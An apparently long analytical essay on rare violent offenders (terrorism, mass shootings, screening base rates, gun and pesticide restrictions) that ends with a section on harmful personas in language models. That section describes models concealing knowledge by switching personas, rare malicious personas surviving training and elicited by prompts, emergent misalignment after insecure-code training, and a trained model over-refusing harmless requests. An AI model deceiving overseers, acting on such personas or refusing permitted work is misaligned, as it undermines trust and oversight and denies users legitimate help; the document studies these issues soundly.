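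In Princeton University's *Negative public opinion an early warning signal for terrorism, Princeton professor says* (2009), Krueger called public opinion "a useful predictor of terrorist activity". Malečková and Stanišić (2014) tested this in *Changes in Public Opinion and the Occurrence of International Terrorism*. They first repeated the original analysis with Gallup polls from 2010 and attacks from 2009 to 2011, and again found a link between disapproval and attacks, though the evidence for it was weaker. They then used the model estimated on the attacks of 2004–2008 to predict the later ones, and concluded that the model was unstable. Either the relationship between opinion and terrorism had changed, or the data on terrorism were too unreliable to measure it.

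The instability is not surprising, because the original result rests on 27 pairs of countries with an average of about four attacks each, and one active cell could account for all the attacks in a pair. Following the same pairs through a sudden change in opinion would be a better test than comparing different pairs at one time. In 2009, Krueger suggested watching whether Barack Obama's election made the United States less unpopular in the region, and whether attacks on Americans then declined.

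## What records of homicide and mass killing show about rare offenders

The American murder rate was the same in 2025 as in the mid-1950s, but mass public shootings have been about 14 times as common since 2000 as they were between 1950 and 1965. Records of killing go back much further than the polls and attack counts used in terrorism research, so researchers can use them to test over a longer period whether the rarest violence falls when more common violence does.

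### How rare the attackers are

Peterson and Densley (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, define a mass public shooting as an incident, mainly in a public place, in which a gunman kills at least four other people. They exclude shootings that are part of another crime, such as a robbery or domestic dispute. They count 198 mass public shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2025, committed by 202 shooters, almost all of whom acted alone.

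The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Global Mass Shooting Factsheet* uses a similar definition and lists 121 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2025, and 34 in the 27 countries now in the European Union. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks with fewer deaths but leaves out gang violence and terrorism. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* counts the attacks that member states classify as terrorist under their own laws.

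| Attacks counted | Place and years | Number | Per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more people shot dead in public | United States, 2000–2025 | 121 | 0.015 |
| Four or more people shot dead in public | European Union, 2000–2025 | 34 | 0.003 |
| Two or more people shot in public, including survivors | United States, 2025 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Completed terrorist attacks | European Union, 2025 | 22 | 0.05 |
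| Completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks | European Union, 2025 | 45 | 0.10 |

Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed terrorist attacks. If three people took part in each of the other ten, there were 42 attackers, or about 0.09 per million. Moskalenko and McCauley put the number of people involved in jihadist violence in the United States in 2016–2018 at fewer than 100, which works out to at most about 0.1 per million a year for that ideology alone.

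At a rate of 0.015 per million a year, slightly more than one American in a million would become a mass public shooter during an 80-year life. Bostrom guessed that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would help to destroy civilisation, was also more than one in a million. But someone who shoots former colleagues may not want to destroy civilisation.

All these rates depend heavily on definitions. WBHM's *After a wave of horrific shootings* (2025) gives totals from two databases of 12 and more than 300 American mass shootings for the same part of 2025. The larger total includes every incident in which at least four people were shot, wherever it happened and whether or not anyone died. Definitions can also change within a database. Mother Jones' *US Mass Shootings, 1982–2026* (2012) changed its minimum number of deaths for cases from January 2013 onwards.

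### Whether mass shootings followed ordinary homicide

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 people, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the estimates began in 1936. Murders fell another 23% in the first half of 2026, according to preliminary figures.

Mass public shootings did not return to their 1950s level. Science News' *Why science still can't pinpoint a mass shooter in the making* gives rates from the criminologist Grant Duwe, who found only three between 1950 and 1965, or about 0.1 per 100 million people a year. The rate rose to 0.52 in the 1970s and was mostly around 1 or below from 1994 to 2004, apart from a spike above 2.5 in 1999. The factsheet's 121 attacks since 2000 amount to a rate of about 1.5.

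Other kinds of mass killing have followed ordinary homicide more closely. *Patterns and prevalence of lethal mass violence* (Duwe, 2020) examined 845 American shootings between 1976 and 2018 that killed at least four people. Only 158 were mass public shootings, and the rest included family killings and shootings during other crimes. Relative to population, mass shootings of all kinds were most common in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the murder rate was also high. But mass public shootings became more frequent and more deadly over the last decade of the study, while the murder rate fell from 5.4 per 100,000 people in 2008 to 5.0 in 2018.

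Recent data show the same split. A database of killings with four or more victims, by any weapon and in any place, recorded 46 in 2019 and 17 by early December 2025, according to Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025). About two-thirds of the killings in that database took place in or around homes. Using the broader definition of Schildkraut and colleagues, the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2025) reports 16 mass public shootings in 2023 and six in 2024. The count rose to 20 in 2025. The murder rate fell by almost a third over those three years. Annual counts of mass public shootings this small vary a lot, but they show no matching decline.

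Duwe (2004), in *Patterns and Prevalence of Mass Murder in Twentieth-Century America*, found 909 cases between 1900 and 1999 and concluded that mass murder was already fairly common in the 1920s and 1930s. Killings of whole families were more common before the 1970s than when the study was done.

Mass public shooters also differ from ordinary murderers in ways that may explain why the two trends diverged. More than a third of those in Peterson and Densley's data killed themselves during the attack, and another fifth provoked the police into killing them, whereas suicide is rare among other killers. About half were connected to the place they attacked. If despair and a grudge against a workplace or school drive many of these attacks, a decline in robberies and street fights would not necessarily prevent them. Killers would then be a mixture of groups, in the sense used for the invented city.

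This is indirect evidence for the share claim. Murderers are already a small minority, and the murder rate depends on drug markets, policing and emergency medicine as well as on how hostile people are. The comparison therefore tests whether a very rare form of violence rises and falls with a less rare one, not whether it rises and falls with the average disposition.

### Weapons, imitation and reporting

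Some of the rise in mass shootings could reflect better records rather than more people wanting to commit them. Duwe's historical study relied on the *New York Times* and FBI homicide reports, and a shooting in a small town in 1955 might have appeared in neither. But at the rate since 2000, the country would have had about 41 mass public shootings between 1950 and 1965, so poor reporting could explain the whole increase only if researchers had missed 38 of them.

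Weapons affect the count because most definitions require at least four deaths. Only three of the 20 attacks in 2025 met that threshold. If deadlier guns had raised that number to six attacks, the count would have doubled with no more attackers. A gunman at a Minneapolis school in August 2025 shot 29 people, but only two died, so his attack is not counted under that definition. Peterson and Densley report that the share of attacks involving an assault-style weapon has increased over time, reaching 60% since 2020.

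Where guns are scarce, records of mass shootings can miss people with similar intentions. Silva notes in *Public Mass Shootings Around the World* that China and Japan have had very few mass shootings but more mass stabbings than other countries. On the day in 2012 when a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a man stabbed 24 people at a primary school in the Chinese village of Chenpeng. All 24 survived, and a database of shootings would not include the attack.

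Imitation can increase the number of attackers even if hostility stays the same. Peterson and Densley cite evidence that mass shootings may cluster in time and that some attackers study earlier ones and use them as a script. Silva finds that attacks in 35 developed countries outside the United States more than doubled from 2000–2010 to 2011–2022, and suggests that people abroad may be copying American shooters.

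In the bell-curve model, a well-known script would lower the threshold for acting. A drop of half a standard deviation would raise the share of people beyond the threshold from about one in 14 million to one in a million, a fourteenfold rise that matches the whole increase in American mass public shootings since the 1950s. A general rise in hostility of the same size would have the same effect, so researchers cannot tell from the number of attacks which of the two happened.

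### How few people commit most violence

Common violence is also concentrated in a small group. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) linked Swedish national registers to count individuals' convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004. The study covered all 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who lived there at age 15.

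| Violent convictions per person | People | Share of the population | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The last two rows together make up the 1% of the population with 63% of the convictions. Some concentration would arise by chance even if everyone were equally violent, but not this much. If every person had faced the same risk of each conviction, only about 350 people would have had three or more, instead of 24,342.

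The share of people convicted of another violent crime rose with each conviction, from 44% after the first to 68% after the third. This could be because people differ greatly in how violent they are and the less violent stop early, because prison and a criminal record make a normal life harder, or because the police watch known offenders more closely.

The study is also limited because it counts convictions, not crimes, and excludes sexual offences and first-generation immigrants. Falk and colleagues had no data on time served, so some people with one conviction may have committed no further crimes only because they were in prison. This matters a good deal for grave offences, since people with one or two violent convictions still accounted for 40% of convictions for aggravated violence, which includes murder.

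*Participation and Frequency in Criminal Convictions across 25 Successive Birth Cohorts* (2019) found that the share of Swedish men with a conviction by age 30 fell from around 40% for those born in 1960 to around 25% for those born in 1984. Yet among men born after 1971, the average number of crimes per convicted man rose slightly.

That rise could have happened without anyone offending more. Suppose 40 men in 100 have convictions, 30 for one crime each and 10 for ten crimes each, an average of 3.25. If 15 of the one-time offenders had never broken the law, the remaining 25 would average 4.6, although the frequent offenders would still have ten crimes each.

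But the number of frequent offenders also fell. *Kriminalitetsutveckling och belastning belyst genom födelsekohortstatistik*, a Swedish report on people born between 1958 and 1991, found fewer people with at least four convictions in the later cohorts. This counts against the share claim for persistent offenders in general, but it is weaker evidence about violence, because the decline was mostly in theft and men's convictions for violence stayed fairly stable. In *Two of a kind*, Aaltonen, Bäckman and Martikainen even found that young violent offenders born in the late 1990s had been convicted of more severe offences than those born a decade earlier, though they offended no more often.

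Persistent offenders are also about 10,000 times as common as people who become mass public shooters. They can become rarer along with ordinary crime, as heavy drinkers did when average drinking fell, but we could infer little from that about a group as small as the shooters. The two groups overlap only in part, since 42% of the shooters in Peterson and Densley's data had no previous contact with the criminal justice system.

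### Why a few attacks cause so many of the deaths

Attacks vary even more in their death tolls than offenders do in their number of convictions. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young analysed more than 19,907 terrorist events in 187 countries between 1968 and 2004 and found that the number of attacks falls with severity roughly as a power law. They then wrote *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) with Kristian Gleditsch. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) notes a similar pattern for attacks within insurgencies and for the size of wars.

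In a pure power law with tail exponent a, the deadliest fraction f of attacks causes this share of all deaths:

f^(1 − 1/a)

If a is 1.4, for example, the deadliest 10% of attacks cause 52% of the deaths and the deadliest 1% cause 27%. The death toll for any decade then depends largely on whether it includes one of the rare, very large attacks. Halving the number of attacks would still halve the expected deaths, but the actual death toll could easily go up. This happened on a small scale in the EU, where completed attacks fell from 34 in 2024 to 22 in 2025 while deaths rose from five to six.

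These death tolls do not show that hostility has a heavy tail too. A man who kills 60 people is not necessarily 15 times as hostile as one who kills four. He may have had a deadlier weapon, a denser crowd or a slower police response. Differences between weapons cannot fully explain the death tolls, since Clauset and Young found the same pattern among attacks with a single type of weapon. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) offers a different mechanism, in which groups merge and break up.

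Suppose hostility in the invented city follows a bell curve, and each person beyond the threshold carries out one attack, with a death toll drawn from a power law. The campaign that lowered everyone's hostility by half a standard deviation would still cut both the number of attackers and the expected deaths by 90%. The death tolls of the remaining attacks would be just as unequal as before, even though the share claim is false in this case.

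### People who were willing but did not act

Records of attacks leave out people who were willing to kill but never did. If W people per million are willing at any time, and each has a chance h of attacking in a given year, the annual rate of attackers is W × h. For American mass public shooters, that rate is about 0.015 per million. It could reflect one willing person per million with a 1.5% chance of attacking each year, or 32 per million, each with a chance of about one in 2,100. If a campaign halved the number of willing people while publicity about earlier attacks doubled each one's chance of attacking, the recorded rate would stay the same.

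Police statistics include some of the people missing from records of completed attacks. EU countries foiled 20 terrorist attacks in 2025, almost as many as attackers completed, and arrested 66 people on suspicion of planning or preparing an attack. But arrests also depend on how hard the police look, and a suspect might never have gone through with the plan.

Willingness may also be temporary. Peterson and Densley describe most mass public shootings as resulting from a personal crisis combined with grievance, isolation and access to guns. Many more people may therefore be willing at some point in their lives than on any given day, and most of them recover without hurting anyone. Records of shootings are even less informative about people who would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one, because someone who would do so but has no interest in guns may never commit a recorded act of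 violence.

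## Trials of changing attitudes, finding dangerous individuals and removing weapons

Governments try to prevent attacks by changing people's attitudes, by finding the individuals who are likely to attack, or by making weapons harder to get. Studies of attitude programmes mostly measured opinions, studies of threat assessment in schools mostly measured suspensions and bullying, and only studies of limits on access to weapons counted deaths.

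### Messages against extremism

A counter-narrative is a message that challenges the story an extremist group tells about its enemies. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, mostly on university and high-school students. In the 11 randomised trials with usable figures, people who received a counter-narrative scored 0.38 standard deviations (SD) lower than a control group on risk factors for radicalisation, such as hostility towards another group or a belief that it is dangerous. Seven weaker studies, which compared the same people before and after, found a change of 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance.

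If willingness to kill followed a bell curve and shifted by 0.38 SD, as these attitudes did, the number of people beyond 4 SDs would fall from about 32 per million to six. The trials give no evidence that it moves that far. None of the 19 studies counted violent acts. Only three measured what Carthy and colleagues classed as violent intent, and none of those found an effect. Even those measures were only distantly related to terrorism. One study asked about support for American military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked whether people agreed with extremist statements.

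*Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) looked for evaluations of more intensive programmes, such as mentoring and family support, for people under 20 who were already radicalised or at risk. Of the 29 studies it included, only one tested whether a programme worked. In that study, 13- to 18-year-olds in an East African city attended a group programme at a mosque. Those who also had a social worker visiting them at home had 82% lower odds of joining a violent extremist group, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 96%.

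Joining a group is much closer to violence than holding an opinion is. But the study did not assign the home visits at random, so the families who received them may already have differed from the others. Lewis and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. They stress that a lack of good evaluations does not mean the programmes are ineffective.

### Whether messages harden the most committed

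A message can improve the average opinion and still push some people towards extremism. Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, tested this on 886 American Muslims. Each participant read either a neutral text about political systems or one of nine short messages against the jihadist group ISIS. Each message came from the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector, and made a social, political or religious argument. Participants then rated statements such as "I would consider joining this group" on a scale from 1 to 7.

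Support for ISIS fell slightly on average. But five of the nine messages backfired among people with a high "need for closure", a strong preference for firm answers that Bélanger and colleagues treat as a risk factor for radicalisation. All three religious messages had this effect, as did the social message when it came from the imam or the defector. The political messages did not clearly backfire, whoever delivered them.

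This resembles the hypothetical campaign that lowered average hostility while widening its spread, but it is weak evidence about committed extremists. The study measured need for closure with just two statements, about enjoying a structured life and disliking unpredictable situations. Among people who read the neutral text, those with a high need for closure were no more favourable to ISIS than anyone else, so the messages backfired among people with a certain thinking style who were not necessarily the most extreme beforehand. The sample was also unusual, in that about half had a postgraduate degree. Average support for ISIS was 3 out of 7, which is hard to reconcile with polls in which only about a tenth of American Muslims justified suicide bombing.

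Other experiments had mixed results. *Countering terrorist narratives*, a study of 150 people, found that asking participants to argue against a terrorist narrative worked better than giving them a ready-made reply. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *How feasible is a counter narrative in preventing radicalisation* adds that the ready-made reply made things worse in some cases, depending on how reflectively people thought. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Counter narratives and the backfire effect* notes that later studies failed to replicate the best-known experiments in which contrary information strengthened people's political beliefs. Contrary information can probably harden people's views, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

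### Screening everyone

A government could try to identify the few people who are going to attack, rather than try to change attitudes. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 100 future attackers, and a test flags 99% of attackers and clears 99% of everyone else. The test catches 99 attackers and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or 99,999. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is an attacker.

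Let b be the base rate of attackers, s the share of attackers that the test catches, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the flagged people to be attackers, f has to be about as small as b, which here means wrongly flagging one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100. If attackers were as rare as American mass public shooters, roughly one person in a million over a lifetime, the 99% test would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every attacker it caught.

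A second 99% test would help a great deal if it made its mistakes independently of the first, leaving 98 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people flagged. But someone who looked dangerous on the first test because of furious posts and a criminal record would probably look dangerous on the second too.

No existing tool is known to come near 99%. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies of six tools, most of them checklists that guide a professional's judgement. The studies covered 1,106 people in all. In every study, the researchers scored people whose history they could already look up, often from news reports and other public sources. None assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent.

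Scores on the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) had a correlation of 0.62 with what people had done, but the results varied widely between studies. Assessors also disagreed more in practice than in research. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research studies, and from 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two studies done in real working conditions.

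Testing a tool on past attackers also makes it seem more useful than it would be for screening. In a research sample of 100 attackers and 100 other people, the 99% test would flag 99 attackers and one innocent person, so 99% of its flags would be correct. If the same test were used on the whole country, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful as checklists for professionals who are already worried about someone, provided they do not base a security decision on the score alone.

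### Starting from threats and preparations

Threat assessment avoids most of the false alarms by starting with people who have made a threat or begun to prepare an attack. In a school, a team that usually includes an administrator, a counsellor and a police officer decides how serious the threat is and how to resolve the problem behind it. The approach depends on attackers revealing their intentions beforehand, which many do. A 2002 report by the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that in more than four out of five school attacks, at least one other person knew of the plan, according to the National Academies' *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024).

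Suppose that 80 of the country's 100 future attackers reveal their plans, and that they are among 10,000 people whom others report for making threats. The same 99% test now gives a very different result:

| People assessed | Future attackers among them | Attackers caught | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, 10 million | 100 | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
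| People reported for threats, 10,000 | 80 | 79 | 99 | 44% |

The drawback is that the team misses the 20 attackers who told nobody. Online posts and purchases may reveal some of them, but a careful attacker acting alone could leave no warning.

Threats are too common to treat every one as a sign of danger. *The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* cites a survey of 9,487 pupils in which more than half of secondary-school boys, and about 40% of girls, said they had threatened someone with violence in the past year. In an early field test of the guidelines, Cornell reported that schools quickly resolved 70% of threats as jokes, outbursts or passing remarks, while the other 30% needed fuller investigation. Schools expelled only three students, and nobody carried out a threat. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the assessments prevented violence, because very few threats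 are carried out anyway.

The best evidence concerns discipline. Cornell (2013) reports a randomised trial of the Virginia guidelines in which students' odds of a long suspension were 65% lower than in schools with a zero-tolerance approach. According to the Learning Policy Institute's *Keeping Schools Safe?*, students who made threats were also more likely to get counselling in schools using the model, and other studies found less bullying in those schools. Most of this research comes from the University of Virginia, where the model originated. The National Academies describe a review of 32 school studies, half of which had no comparison group.

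Other evaluations also measured outcomes other than violence. *Protecting Educators* describes a trial in 98 German schools that measured what teachers knew about warning signs and how safe staff felt. *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* comes closer to measuring violence. It examined 100 cases at Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which deals with people who harass or threaten public figures, and compared their worrying behaviour and contacts with the police before and after the centre stepped in. People tend to come to a unit's attention when their behaviour is at its worst, so many would have calmed down without help, which makes any such comparison hard to interpret.

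Threat assessment can also harm the people it wrongly identifies. The Learning Policy Institute cites an investigation that found schools in Albuquerque had, for three years running, disproportionately referred Black students and those in special education. Another investigation found that only half of Texas school districts had teams with the required expertise.

### Gas and pesticides

The best evidence for access restriction comes from suicide. British homes used to burn coal gas, which contains carbon monoxide, and in 1963 more than 40% of people who killed themselves in England and Wales did so with it. Over the following years, suppliers switched to cheaper gas that contained little or no carbon monoxide. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew described the consequences in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988):

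| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| All other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 |

Nobody designed the change to affect anyone's state of mind, but the total number of suicides fell by 35% while suicide kept rising in most other European countries.

In the British figures, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by other methods rose by 324. Some people may therefore have switched methods, as sceptics of access restriction argue that determined people will. If suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, at most about one in seven of the people who would have used gas died in another way. The true proportion could be higher, because suicides by other methods might otherwise have fallen for unrelated reasons.

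Sri Lanka banned the most toxic pesticides in 1995 and another, endosulfan, in 1998. The suicide rate, which had reached 47 per 100,000 in 1995, halved by 2005. David Gunnell and colleagues (2007) counted 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the ten years before. Trends in unemployment, divorce, drinking and the civil war did not appear to explain the fall. Many people could still take a pesticide in a crisis, but the pesticides still available were less likely to kill them.

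The effect of substitution therefore depends on how deadly the new method is compared with the old one. If a share u of people switch to a method that kills k times as many people per attempt, and the rest make no attempt, deaths will be u × k times the original number. For example, if 70% of would-be gunmen switched to knives, and knives killed a fifth as many people per attack, deaths would fall by 86% even though most of the attackers went ahead.

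Findings about suicide are an imperfect guide to preventing mass murder. Many suicidal crises pass quickly, so a small obstacle can save a life, whereas some attackers plan for months and would have time to look for another weapon. But the two problems overlap, since many mass public shooters are suicidal.

### Australia's firearm law

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement. The public health researcher Simon Chapman and two co-authors explain that it banned almost all private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and made owners sell them to the state. The agreement also required owners to register their guns and removed self-defence as an accepted reason to have one. *Strict gun laws ended mass shootings in Australia*, published by Science News Explores, reports that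 the government bought and destroyed more than 650,000 firearms.

A 2018 study by Chapman's team found that Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the next 22 (ScienceAlert). At the earlier rate, there would have been about 16 more (The New Daily, 2018). The researchers put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at one in 200,000 (University of Sydney, *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia*, 2018).

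The researcher Samara McPhedran objected that mass shootings are rare, so a long gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the shootings were independent. If they were, and each of the 13 was equally likely to happen at any time in the 40 years, the chance that all of them fell in the first 18 years is (18/40)¹³, or about one in 32,000. But some attackers imitate earlier ones, and if the 13 shootings amounted to four independent clusters, the chance would be (18/40)⁴, or about one in 24.

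The run also depends on how a mass shooting is defined. In 2014 a farmer in New South Wales shot dead his wife and three children, which would have broken the run if the minimum had been four victims instead of five. Some states had also tightened their laws before 1996, after massacres in Melbourne and Sydney in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020). The Washington Times (2018) reported that Chapman's team accepted it could not establish a direct causal link.

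Australia has had mass shootings since the study appeared. Two months later, in May 2018, a man in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach. Even so, at the rate before Port Arthur, the country would have had about 21 such shootings between that massacre and the end of 2025.

McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out in 2011 that New Zealand had gone more than a decade without a mass shooting, even though it had kept many semi-automatic rifles legal. This made it look like a counterexample until 2019, when an Australian living there killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with semi-automatic weapons bought in New Zealand. One attack cannot settle the comparison, but it shows that a decade without a mass shooting is weak evidence in a country of under five million people. It also shows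 that someone can get round a national restriction by moving to a country with laxer laws.

Some Australian killers used other methods. An arsonist killed 15 people at a hostel in Childers, Queensland, in 2000, and a man with a knife killed six at a Sydney shopping centre in 2024. Fire can be as deadly as a gun, so k in the formula above is not always small. There is little sign that people switched methods in ordinary killings and suicides. Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths* reports that intentional gun deaths fell faster after the law than before. In the 2016 study behind that report, Chapman and his co-authors found that suicides and homicides without guns fell even more. This is evidence against the idea that many people switched methods, but it also suggests that something besides the gun law was reducing violent deaths.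 They concluded that they could not tell how much of the fall in gun deaths was due to the law.

### Why a programme that works can seem to fail

The evidence on gas is clearer than the evidence on mass shootings, largely because suicide is more common. With 5,714 suicides a year, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 150, so it can't explain a fall of 2,021. Mass shootings are far too rare for a change in their number to be this clear.

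Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a programme that halves the number of attackers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of significance, they need to expect about 45 attacks in the control group and 23 in the programme group. At the American rate of about 0.015 mass public shootings per million people per year, 45 shootings would take three billion person-years. Even if each group were as large as the whole US population, the trial would have to last nearly nine years.

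A realistic trial would be much smaller. If it recorded four attacks in the control group and two in the programme group, the difference would not be statistically significant, and the result would be compatible with anything from a 95% reduction in attacks to more than a threefold increase. A finding of "no significant effect on attacks" would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the programme worked.

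A programme that does nothing can also appear to succeed. Cornell told the National Academies workshop that schools using the Virginia model had seen no shootings, but added that this could not prove the model prevents them, because shootings are so rare. Suppose one school in 100,000 has a mass shooting each year. A group of 500 schools would then average one every 200 years, even without threat assessment.

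Trials give clearer results when they measure something more common than massacres, such as bullying, but a programme might halve bullying across 500 schools and have no effect on the one student planning a massacre.

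## Experiments on harmful personas that remain after language models are trained

Researchers can train a language model towards harmful behaviour, measure how far the change spreads, and then train the model back. No one can run a similar trial that makes ordinary people more murderous and then measures how easily they recover. In language models, a small amount of training can suppress harmful behaviour in many situations at once, but it can also bring that behaviour back.

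### One character among many

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to write many characters in pre-training, and post-training makes it more likely to write as one of them, the Assistant. The model can still write as the others, including any malicious ones, but is less likely to.

Some odd behaviour early in post-training supports this account. Assistants sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI. Developers don't reward this, so it probably comes from fiction in the pre-training text. Post-training also seems to reuse most of what pre-training built. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the components that researchers identified inside a model were specific to the post-trained version.

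Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. At one extreme, the underlying network might have alien aims of its own and only play the part of the Assistant. At the other, it might be like an operating system that runs characters but has no aims of its own.

They also describe how a model could deceive people without containing a deceptive character. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The model now conceals what it knows, but neither character lies, so a search for dishonest personas would find nothing.

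### Whether training can reach a persona it never samples

Much of post-training scores a sample of the model's own replies, so a behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample isn't scored.

Suppose a harmful persona writes one reply in 10 million, and the developer samples a million replies. The chance that the persona never appears is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

So there is a 90% chance that training never penalises it directly. The developer would need about 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

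This does not fully protect the persona, because the model's characters share weights, and an update that changes one can change the others. The probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt also add up to one, so making good replies more likely makes the rest less likely in total.

Marks and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this argument, in which training works roughly like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and it adds weight to the characters who would probably have written it. Let L be the chance that the harmful persona would write a given training reply, divided by the chance that the Assistant would. If L is the same for every example, then after n examples

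odds of the harmful persona = original odds × Lⁿ

If the harmful persona is half as likely as the Assistant to write each reply, 20 training examples cut its odds about a millionfold, even though the persona never appears in training. If it is 99.9% as likely, the same cut takes about 14,000 examples. If it is exactly as likely, no number of examples changes its odds.

On this view, the personas that survive training behave like the Assistant in every situation that training covers and differently elsewhere, and rarity alone doesn't protect a persona. Training on courteous conversation would soon remove the weight of a character who insults everyone, but not that of one who is courteous in conversation and ruthless when put in charge of a company's computers.

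Marks and colleagues think the Bayesian picture is somewhat too strong, because post-training does more than make existing characters more or less likely. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it tends to avoid. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the preferred task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. Post-training on the Assistant's replies had also changed what the model wrote in the user's voice.

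Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, found that training had wider effects. They trained a small model on 66 short statements from personality tests, teaching it, for example, to disagree with "I insult people". None of the statements mentioned harmful requests, yet the model almost stopped complying with such requests, even when the researchers used several known attack methods. It also became somewhat more overcautious, refusing 66% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 53%.

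These results count against the idea that training can't affect what it never samples. They don't show that it affects every persona equally.

### How context can raise a small weight

Bayes' rule also shows why a persona with a tiny weight can still matter. The odds that the harmful persona is speaking, given the text so far, are

prior odds × (chance of that text under the harmful persona / chance of it under the Assistant)

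If the prior odds of the harmful persona are one in a million and the text is a million times more likely under that persona, the odds become even, and about half the replies to that text will come from it. If the text is only a thousand times more likely, the odds are still one in a thousand. A model can therefore have a tiny average rate of harmful replies, yet give them about half the time to a few queries.

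In 2023 Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that if a model still has any chance of showing a behaviour after training, some prompt can make it likely to do so.

The existence of such a prompt doesn't show how often anyone would write it. Reducing the weight still helps, because with prior odds of one in a trillion, the same text would raise the odds only to one in a million. The calculation also assumes that a post-trained model still infers the speaker from the text, as a pre-trained model does. Kang and colleagues think post-training largely stops the model's personality from depending on the text. If they are right, context would have less effect than the formula implies.

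### What it means to find a harmful persona

Researchers who report a harmful persona in a model may have shown any of the following, and none of them implies the next.

| Finding | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the persona | Strengthening part of its internal activity makes it act in character | Whether that ever happens without interference |
| More training can bring the persona back | The model misbehaves after extra training | Whether it would misbehave without that training |
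| The persona appears unprompted | The model does harm that nobody requested | How often this happens, and whether a persona is the cause |

A model's ability to represent a harmful persona is weak evidence by itself that the model is dangerous, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being likely to murder anyone. A model needs to represent malicious people to predict novels and news reports well, and perhaps also to recognise malice in its users.

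### The toxic persona feature

The best evidence that a harmful persona can be represented in a model comes from research on emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some expressed a desire to harm people.

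The persona selection model offers an explanation. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code gives more weight to malicious characters. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues report that the broad misalignment doesn't appear in that case, even though the code is the same.

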